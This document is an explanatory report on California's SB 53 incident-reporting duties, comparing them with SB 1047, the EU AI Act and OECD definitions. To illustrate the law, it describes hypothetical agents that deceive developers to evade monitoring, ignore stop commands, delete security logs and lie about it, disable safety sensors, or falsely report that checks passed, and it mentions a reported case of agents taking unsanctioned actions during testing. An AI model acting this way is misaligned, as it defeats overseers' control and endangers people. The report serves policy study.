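# Reporting catastrophic AI safety incidents: the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines, and how reporting compares with audits before release

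## What the reporting duty is and how it became law

California requires the companies that train the most powerful AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Both deadlines come from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It made California the first US state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The 15-day reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. Lawmakers explained in the opening findings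 of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) that public authorities need prompt word of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" to respond when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities.

### Who and what the law covers

The definitions build on the term "foundation model", meaning an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A computing cluster performing 10^20 operations a second would take about eleven and a half days to reach that threshold.

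A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so a company can owe the state a report before its first frontier model is finished. A "large" frontier developer also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the Attorney General can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, only from large developers.

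Catastrophic risk has a precise and rather demanding meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
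- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. A risk of an unsupervised cyberattack that would destroy $900 million of property and injure nobody is too small to meet the definition. The term matters for reporting because two of the four kinds of critical safety incident depend on it. The four kinds range from the theft of a model to a model deceiving its developer.

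The reporting duty covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models, released or not, although the Legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI after deployment. The reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. SB 53 uses that phrase in several of its duties but does not define it. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. In practice, internal use is the company's own use of a model, including staff using an unreleased model in their work and testing it before release.

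### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

Governments have several ways to find out whether a frontier developer is managing these risks. The lightest is to make the company publish its own plan. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it would respond to a critical safety incident. The company chooses the substance, but it breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

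In a pre-release audit, an outside party examines a model or its safeguards before the public can use the model. The audit can stop a dangerous release if the auditors know what to look for and the model behaves the same way under examination as it would in use. SB 53 does not require such an audit, nor does it require developers to give outside evaluators any particular role. It does require a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to disclose, with each new model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

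Incident reporting gives the authority information about events that have actually happened, including ones that no framework or audit anticipated, but only after something has gone wrong.

In the California debate, "audit" has often meant a compliance audit, in which an outsider checks whether a company has met its legal duties or followed its own rules. Such an audit need not involve testing a particular model before it is released.

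### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the first attempt at a frontier AI law, in February 2024. The bill, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. Before training a model, a company would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The company could not have released a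 model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

From January 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the findings. This compliance audit would have covered the company's testing before release, but no release would have had to wait for the auditor's approval.

SB 1047 would have set a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Developers would have had to notify the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of facts that gave them a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The bill defined incidents broadly, including events such as the escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) or a critical failure of technical controls, as long as the event "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm".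 A near miss that hurt nobody could therefore have counted. Penalties for the most serious violations could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for repeat violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The Legislature passed the bill over strong opposition from the technology industry. The bill's critics included the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Li soon helped shape what replaced it.

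Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which he thought the bill lacked. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The message contains no specific objection to the audits or to the 72-hour deadline.

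### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

That same month Newsom asked three people to work out an alternative: Li, of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill and offered principles under the motto "trust but verify". Trust reflects the fact that developers know far more about their models than any government does. Verification is included because companies have sometimes kept such knowledge to themselves, which the working group illustrated with the history of the tobacco and oil industries.

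Much of the report concerns missing information. It cites an index that scored 14 major developers on their openness in 2024. They averaged 31 percent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 percent for disclosing what happens once their models are in use. To help fill this last gap, Bommasani and colleagues recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report harmful reactions to drugs and vaccines already on sale.

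They thought reporting was particularly useful for a technology that nobody fully understands, because regulators can learn about new kinds of harm without listing them all in advance. They also expected it to be fairly cheap, because a company bears a reporting cost only when something happens. (The government's costs may be substantial. The same report cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years.) They advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones, and widening the criteria with experience. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

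The reporting duty was not meant to replace outside scrutiny of the models. Bommasani and colleagues called third-party risk assessment "essential", arguing that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of what they build. They even suggested that a developer might be exempted from mandatory incident reports if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary of the results.

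### The passage of SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a more modest bill, mostly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 9, a few weeks after the working group reported, he announced amendments that turned it into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

For part of that summer, the bill contained both incident reporting and audits. According to a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Amendments in early September removed the audit requirement. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to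 $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm.

The committee's September analysis described the narrowing as an attempt to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it and several other business groups wanted further changes. The Senate gave its final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor.

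SB 53 does not seem to answer Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall only on companies with high revenues. The Legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that this might call for further legislation. SB 53 requires less of the companies it covers than SB 1047 would have, since it dropped the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It kept incident reporting, with a longer deadline and a narrower definition of an incident. Newsom's *SB 53 Signing Message* (2025) lists the state's ability to monitor and respond to critical safety incidents among the law's main purposes. Bommasani and colleagues had presented their principles as a package, but the Legislature adopted only part of what they recommended on outside assessment.

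New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that also require incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. The European Union's AI Act has a separate reporting scheme based on the term "serious incident".

California has begun to revisit its choice. In September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems that had acted outside their developers' control, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He has also signed two bills that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 covers independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. On November 18 his administration recommended wider incident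 reporting and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The testing requirement would go further than the yearly compliance audits in SB 1047, but it is still a proposal.

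## Which events must be reported

A frontier developer must report an event to California only if it fits one of four descriptions in SB 53. Three of the four apply only if someone has been harmed.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

**Theft or tampering.** One type of critical safety incident occurs when somebody accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authorization and this results in death or bodily injury. The California Legislature did not specify who the intruder must be, so a foreign intelligence service, a dishonest employee and perhaps even the model itself could qualify. A single injury is enough, and it need not be serious. Theft alone, however, does not qualify. If a criminal group copies a model's weights in March and uses the model in October to cripple a hospital's computers, and a patient dies, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only in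 October. The authorities could have taken precautions during those seven months.

Property damage does not count under this description. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether reporting rules capture the events they are meant to, treats property damage as if it counted. The paper quotes the whistleblower part of SB 53, which defines the same term slightly more broadly.

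**Catastrophic harm.** The next description is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". SB 53 does not make clear how much harm must occur. The natural reading is that the risk has materialized only once a disaster exceeds the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A court might well read the description more broadly, because the Legislature asked for the act to be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". It could then include an attack in which terrorists use a model's expert help to release nerve gas in a crowded station, even if quick treatment keeps the toll to three deaths.

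The definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks, so a company could argue that an unforeseeable disaster falls outside it. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

**Loss of control.** A developer must report losing control of a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. For example, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software or machinery) might ignore a command to stop while running a production line. The developer must report this if a machine then crushes a worker's hand, but not if the machine destroys $10 million of equipment and hurts nobody.

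**Deception.** The last description has five conditions:

- the model uses deceptive techniques;
- it uses them against its developer, and not just against a customer or a member of the public;
- it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior;
- the manner of it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

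Nobody has to be hurt, and the words "to subvert" suggest that a failed attempt can count.

The exception for evaluations appears to cover only those designed to elicit deception. Developers build these tests to find out whether a model will lie to its overseers, and the state would learn little from a separate report on every lie. The exception would not seem to apply if a model deceived its developer during a capability test, such as one of its programming skills. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed cases in which agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability testing. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

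In California, a near miss is therefore reportable only if it involves deception. Gomez and colleagues read the law this way, as do Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, also notes that New York has adopted California's definition. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers of models below the computing threshold for frontier models to report the same kinds of event.

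### The EU and OECD definitions

The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the definition and suggests how to read it. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
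- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU rules, one death is enough to require a report, whether or not anyone stole the model or lost control of it. Harm to health can include a hospital stay, or a psychological illness that keeps someone from functioning day to day, whereas two of California's four descriptions of a reportable incident require death or bodily injury. The rules differ most on property damage. The Commission would treat damage as serious if it exceeds 5 percent of the property's purchase price and leaves the property unable to serve its purpose. A single ruined machine could qualify, while the threshold in California's SB 53 is $1 billion.

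SB 53 has no counterpart to the clause on fundamental rights. The Commission's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity, though the Commission would count only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. The EU definition covers disruption to infrastructure only if it is irreversible, so a blackout that engineers fix in a day would probably not qualify unless it also led to one of the other harms, such as a death.

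The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized the definition's vague and undefined terms. Gomez and colleagues object to the fundamental-rights clause in particular. To apply it, a developer would have to list every relevant legal duty, decide what would breach each one and work out how a breach would appear in its data.

The guidance covers only "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of medical devices. The European Commission announced the draft guidance on its page *AI Act* (2025), which gave August 2026 as the start date for this reporting duty. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, now gives December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

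Frontier developers have a separate duty because they provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. They must report any serious incident caused by the development or use of such a model, according to the EU AI Act's *Recital 115*. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting this duty, goes further than the Act in two ways. It asks companies to report any "serious cybersecurity breach", including the theft of model weights, without requiring that anyone be hurt. Companies that sign it also agree to report even when they only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to the harm.

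However, the Code also provides that the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's wording, and the Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the four harms. A company could therefore argue that a theft with no further consequences is not a serious incident. In *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, another law firm, Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open, seemingly with this sort of problem in mind.

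The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies do not have to report near misses individually, but when they report a serious incident, they must include any relevant pattern of near misses. They must also update their Model Report, which explains to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, if a near miss gives them reason to think that this justification no longer holds. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss, but more slowly than it would learn of a serious incident, and only if the company thinks the near miss is important enough.

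The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed calling an event an "AI incident" if it involves actual harm and an "AI hazard" if the harm is only potential (*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, 2024). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. In these terms, the AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, while SB 53 requires reports of a few kinds of incident and one narrow kind of hazard.

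The OECD's definitions are meant to make records from different countries comparable, but they do not require companies to report anything. The records are not currently comparable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no agreement on how to analyze AI incident data or compare it over time.

### Why the definitions are hard to apply

SB 53 describes causation with phrases such as "results in", "causing" and "materially contribute", but gives no test for any of them. The European Commission proposes a test for high-risk systems, under which an incident caused the harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it. Indirect causes would also count. For example, if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, the system's error would be a cause of the patient's injury.

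The test works less well when a person who is already unwell talks to a chatbot for months and then comes to harm. Gomez and colleagues concluded that nobody can answer the question for psychological harm by looking at individual conversations. They also examined an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. The case failed the first step of the researchers' own reporting scheme. A strict test of causation can exclude an alarming event simply because nobody yet knows what the model contributed.

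California's SB 53 does not define deception or loss of control. Suppose a programming agent tells its developer that a security check has passed when the agent never ran it. This might be a deceptive technique or the kind of ordinary error that language models often make. The EU Code describes deception as behavior that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, which suggests that one false statement is not enough, but SB 53 has no such qualifier.

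What counts as loss of control is just as uncertain. An agent might keep working for ten minutes after an engineer tells it to stop, until the engineer cuts off its access. The Code describes the risk of loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The engineer could not direct the agent but did shut it down, so companies might disagree about whether this was a loss of control or a successful shutdown.

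A catastrophic risk must concern a single incident, so whether harm spread over many people qualifies can depend on how incidents are counted. If an unsupervised agent steals $200 from each of ten million bank accounts, the total is $2 billion. That exceeds the billion-dollar threshold if the thefts count as one incident, but not if each counts separately. Sidhu and colleagues list two related questions among the field's unsolved problems: when one incident ends and another begins, and how to count a failure that recurs across many copies of a model.

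The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to group technical incidents that share a root cause, so that many small failures can together count as one reportable incident. Gomez and colleagues found no such rule in SB 53.

Grouping would not help much with harm that has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The figure does not measure how many of them the chatbot made worse, and some would have been ill anyway. But if it did make many of them worse, no single event would mark the harm. The study suggests borrowing from banks, which expect a certain level of fraud losses and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. A developer could do the same with signs of distress among its users,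 but companies would first have to agree on what to measure and collect enough data to know what is normal, which they have not yet done.

SB 53 requires a developer to report deception by a model only if it demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk, but does not specify what the increase is measured against. Suppose an agent switches off a monitoring tool and tells staff that the tool is still running. It may have taken a clumsy shortcut that will never recur, or every copy of the model may have the same tendency, and engineers might need weeks of experiments to find out which. The company has to judge how dangerous the behavior is to know whether it owes the state a report, but an investigation would be done largely to find that out.

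The OECD's phrase "could plausibly lead to" raises the same difficulty. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, gives the example of a developer that learns someone will use its system to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. The developer's staff on duty may know too little about water systems to judge whether the attack could plausibly cause a disaster.

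Ortega, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes that companies do most of this thinking before they release a model. A developer would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security, made up of specific claims backed by test results, and would then have to report any event that weakened one of those claims. If a company had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack the power grid, and then found the model helping someone attack a substation, it would know at once that it had to report. Ortega acknowledges that this would give companies a reason to claim as little as possible. A government body might have to review the claims before release, which would bring back some of the outside scrutiny that the Legislature removed from SB 53.

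**Incidents in customers' products.** Many people use frontier models through other companies' products. Suppose a software firm uses a frontier model in a program for hospitals, and the program recommends a dangerous dose. The hospital knows that a patient was injured, and the software firm may know that its program recommended the dose. The model's developer may have only a record of some text about medicines, or no record at all. Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer often sees the dangerous behavior without learning that it caused harm, and that the people who see the harm don't know about the behavior.

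Automated monitoring will not catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of technical incidents. The EU Code asks companies to check outside sources such as police reports, news stories and social media, and to tell customers and users how to report problems. California's SB 53 counts its deadline from the day the developer discovers an incident, and does not explicitly require developers to search for incidents at their customers. It does require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents. Members of the public can also report incidents directly to Cal OES, which may help if they know that a frontier model was involved.

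### High and low thresholds

Clearer wording would solve some of these problems, but lawmakers would still have to decide how serious an event must be before a company has to report it. The state would miss warnings if the threshold were too high, but lowering it would leave officials searching for the important cases among many minor ones.

The European Commission defends a fairly high threshold. It describes the word "serious" as a filter that keeps authorities from being sent information about incidents that need no action. Bommasani and colleagues likewise advised California to begin with a tightly defined set of harms. Developers' own monitoring systems already produce so many alerts that sorting through them is a significant burden for staff, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A duty to report every suspicious output would pass some of that burden on to Cal OES.

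Gomez and colleagues think that current thresholds exclude too much. Their example is a cyberattack that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm but falls below both of SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe. They also argue that some events should be reportable before anyone is hurt, if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organization can see both the danger and its effects. Their list of such events includes the theft of model weights and help with weapons of mass destruction. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule on smallpox, which requires countries to report even a single case.

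The researchers tested their ideas by applying their own eight-part scheme to ten cases, most of them real and documented. They designed the scheme to decide which incidents need an international response, a somewhat different purpose from that of California's SB 53. It marked five cases for escalation and two for a lower-level alert, and discarded three. Because the researchers chose and judged the ten cases themselves, the results cannot show how often SB 53 would miss something important. The study is more convincing as a demonstration that the gaps exist, since anyone can check this against the text of the law. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps, including the lack of any duty to report near misses, in their survey of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own.

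Other dangerous industries require reports of events that hurt nobody. Ortega describes a US nuclear plant that notified the regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment structure had been inoperable for eight hours. The structure helps keep radiation in if the reactor melts down, but there was no sign of a meltdown. Nuclear operators can make such reports quickly because the rules name specific equipment. Comparable rules for AI would have to name events that a company can recognize without first estimating the risk.

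The reporting threshold could be higher for some kinds of events than for others. A company that discovers its weights have been stolen can be fairly sure the incident is serious, and such thefts are presumably rare. Requiring a report of every theft, whether or not anyone was injured, would therefore add few reports for Cal OES to review. False statements by agents are far more common, so deception needs a filter, even if "materially increased catastrophic risk" is hard to apply. Lawmakers could also keep a high threshold for mandatory reports and add a voluntary channel for lesser events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers this combination, drawing on nine case studies from safety-critical industries.

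### Four invented events

The table applies the Californian and European definitions to four invented events. The answers are based on the wording of the texts, and a regulator or court might decide some of the cases differently.

| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy a frontier model's weights. Nobody is injured. | No report: the theft has not led to death or injury. | Doubtful: the theft would have to count as serious harm to property. | Report, as a serious cybersecurity breach. |
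| A man dies after a chatbot advises him to stop taking his heart medicine. | No report: there was no theft, loss of control or deception of the developer, and one death is not a catastrophe. | Report, if he would probably have lived without the advice. | Report, even if the developer only has reasonable grounds to suspect a link. |
| An agent working inside its developer deletes a security log and tells staff that the log is intact. | Report only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. | No report: none of the listed harms has occurred. | No separate report, but the developer may have to update its Model Report. |
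| A model gives a group expert help with a biological weapon. Police arrest the group before it produces anything. | No report: the risk was catastrophic, but no harm resulted. | No report: none of the listed harms has occurred. | No separate report, but the developer would probably have to update its Model Report. |

A public safety agency would probably most want to hear about the stolen weights and the attempted bioweapon, but SB 53 doesn't require a report of either. Of the four events, only the deleted log might be reportable in California, and it could turn out to be trivial. The OECD would class the bioweapon attempt as a hazard, and the man's death as an incident if the advice contributed to it.

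Small changes to the facts would alter several of these answers. If the hackers later used the stolen model in an attack that injured one person, the theft would become reportable in California. If the agent had deleted a customer's log and lied only to the customer, SB 53 would not apply, because the agent would not have deceived its developer. SB 53 also would not apply if the developer had set up the situation to see whether the agent would tamper with logs. If a member of the group had fallen seriously ill while handling a toxin, the case could count as a serious incident in the EU. In California, the answer would depend on whether one conspirator's illness amounts to the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".

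## How the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines work

The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines appear in section 22757.13(c) of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces in full.

### What the law requires

**The 15-day report.** A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES "within 15 days of discovering" it, regardless of when it happened. If an agent escapes its developer's control and injures a warehouse worker on January 10, and the developer first learns of this on May 20, the report is due on June 4. The opening summary of the California Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 analysis loosely describes the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". On that reading, the report would have been due on January 25, almost four months before the developer learned of the incident.

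The 15 days include weekends and, under California's usual method of counting, start the day after discovery. Companies file through an online portal linked from the page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and they can file early.

The 24-hour deadline applies once a developer learns that an incident of this kind "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be days or weeks after it discovered the incident. If the danger has already passed, only the 15-day report is due. This would be the case if a model caused an explosion that killed several people, but engineers shut the model down before the developer heard about the deaths.

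Under SB 53, the developer must choose an authority appropriate to the nature of the incident, including any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That could be a fire department if a factory is leaking toxic gas, or the FBI if an AI agent is attacking hospital networks in several states. The law does not specify how to make this disclosure, so a phone call would presumably be enough.

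Only physical danger triggers the 24-hour deadline. Suppose an agent has already caused one injury and is now about to destroy $2 billion worth of a bank's records. If nobody else is likely to be hurt, the developer can wait 15 days to tell Cal OES, even though the expected damage is twice the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The danger must also be imminent, a term SB 53 doesn't define. A danger expected within the hour clearly qualifies, but one expected next week might not.

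A developer that learns more after filing its first report "may file an amended report", but this is optional and has no deadline. For example, if a company reports that one agent malfunctioned and later finds the same fault in every copy of the model, section 22757.13(c) does not require it to tell Cal OES unless the new finding is a separate critical safety incident.

### How the Legislature set the deadlines

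Senator Wiener's earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, set a single deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident to the Attorney General, however urgent the incident was.

SB 53 also had one deadline when Wiener turned it into a transparency bill in July 2025, but it was 15 days. The report would still have gone to the Attorney General. In its July 16 analysis, the Assembly's privacy committee noted the difference from New York's frontier AI bill, which then had a 72-hour deadline. The committee asked whether an effective response required prompt reporting, and whether the Attorney General was the right official to deal with an imminent threat.

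Wiener agreed to add a shorter reporting deadline for emergencies. The committee approved the bill with this and other new requirements the same day, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The 24-hour deadline therefore dates from July, although the Legislature did not settle its wording until September.

The committee said it wanted two tiers because police and similar agencies can respond to an emergency faster than the Attorney General can. Neither its July analysis nor its September analysis explains why the deadlines are 15 days and 24 hours. The Legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe timely reporting as "essential" but do not discuss how long a company needs.

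The California Chamber of Commerce and allied business groups accepted that 15 days might be reasonable, but they wanted flexibility rather than a different number of days, because a company might not know all the facts by then. They repeated the objection in September, according to the California Legislature's analysis for the final Assembly vote. Anthropic listed the 15-day deadline among the bill's requirements in its letter of support and did not object to it.

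The September amendments changed the reporting rules in several ways:

- Cal OES replaced the Attorney General as the recipient of the 15-day report.
- Both deadlines now applied to every frontier developer, and not only to large ones.
- Companies gained the option of amending their reports, which partly answered the business groups' objection.
- The Legislature removed a 30-day grace period that would have protected some companies from penalties for a first late report.

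A smaller change weakened the emergency deadline. The July wording required disclosure "as soon as practicable, and in no event later than 24 hours", while the final law requires it "within 24 hours". A company that could warn the police in ten minutes would have had to do so under the July wording, but the final rule lets it wait up to 24 hours.

The committee did not explain why Cal OES replaced the Attorney General. In July it had justified the emergency tier by arguing that law enforcement would be able to respond "in ways the AG may not be." In September it used the same sentence with Cal OES in place of the Attorney General. The argument is weaker for Cal OES, which coordinates the state's disaster response, than for the Attorney General, who is mainly a lawyer. It still has some force because a local fire department can reach a burning building sooner than a state office can.

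The committee's example of an emergency also fits the final law badly. In both analyses, it imagined a developer detecting that its model had helped somebody develop a bioweapon. A press release from Wiener's office likewise lists weapons threats enabled by a model among the incidents that companies must report. But the 24-hour deadline, though meant for imminent harm, applies only to critical safety incidents. The definition of those mostly covers harm that has already happened, so a plot that the developer detects before anyone is hurt will not usually qualify.

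### Speed and accuracy

A short deadline gives the authorities more time to act. If a developer discovers that an AI agent has disabled the safety controls at a chemical plant, the fire department must hear about it in time to evacuate the neighborhood. It needs the plant's address, the nature of the danger and the phone number of somebody who understands the system, but it does not need to know why the agent disabled the controls.

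Early reports contain more mistakes. On the first day, a company may not know whether a strange log entry reflects an attack, a software bug or an unannounced test. Writing the report also takes time from the engineers who understand the model best, who are probably also trying to contain it. A lawyer will usually want to check the text, which takes more of the engineers' time.

A longer deadline gives the company time to find out what went wrong. Over two weeks, engineers can go through the logs, try to reproduce the behavior and check whether other copies of the model have the same problem. A report based on that work is more useful to officials who want to prevent future incidents, but it may arrive too late to help them respond to the current one.

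The right balance depends on what the authority could do with the information. Suppose nine out of ten first-day alarms turn out to be mistaken. Nine unnecessary calls are acceptable if the tenth would let the police save lives. But if the tenth concerns an agent that lied about a log file last week and that engineers have since shut down, the authority could do little on the first day anyway. It would have ten hurried reports to read and would learn less about the one real incident.

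This is the best argument for having two tiers. A single 72-hour deadline like the one in SB 1047 would be too late for the chemical plant and perhaps too early for a useful account of the log file. With two deadlines, the first message can be short and possibly wrong, and the written report can follow when the company knows more.

The two-tier system also has drawbacks. The company decides whether a risk is imminent, and it may be tempted to say it isn't, since a call to the police can bring unwelcome attention. SB 53 also has no deadline between 24 hours and 15 days. Suppose a model learns to deceive its developer's monitoring tools, and other companies use the same tools. Nobody is in immediate physical danger, so the state might not hear about it for two weeks, during which the other companies' models could exploit the same weakness. Requiring a brief notice after three days and a full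 report later would have dealt with such cases.

The business groups' complaint about missing facts seems only partly justified. A 15-day report must include a "short and plain statement" of what happened, but it doesn't have to identify the cause, and the company can amend it later. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest early mistake should not break that rule. The complaint is stronger for deception by a model, because the report has to explain why the incident qualifies, and it might take more than 15 days to establish that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

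### A worked example

Suppose a developer's agent schedules the robots in a factory. On March 1 at 9:00 a.m., an automated monitor flags a mismatch between the agent's status messages and the factory's own records. Engineers investigate, and on March 4 at 3:00 p.m. the company concludes that the agent has been sending false messages to get around its monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This is a critical safety incident. On March 6 at 10:00 a.m., an engineer finds that the agent has also switched off the sensors that stop the robots when a person is nearby. People are working next to the robots, so there is an imminent risk of serious injury.

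| Time | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 9:00 a.m. | The monitor flags odd behavior. | If this is discovery, the 15-day report is due on March 16. |
| March 4, 3:00 p.m. | The company concludes that a critical safety incident has occurred. | If this is discovery, the 15-day report is due on March 19. |
| March 6, 10:00 a.m. | The company finds an imminent risk of serious injury. | The 24-hour disclosure is due on March 7 at 10:00 a.m. |

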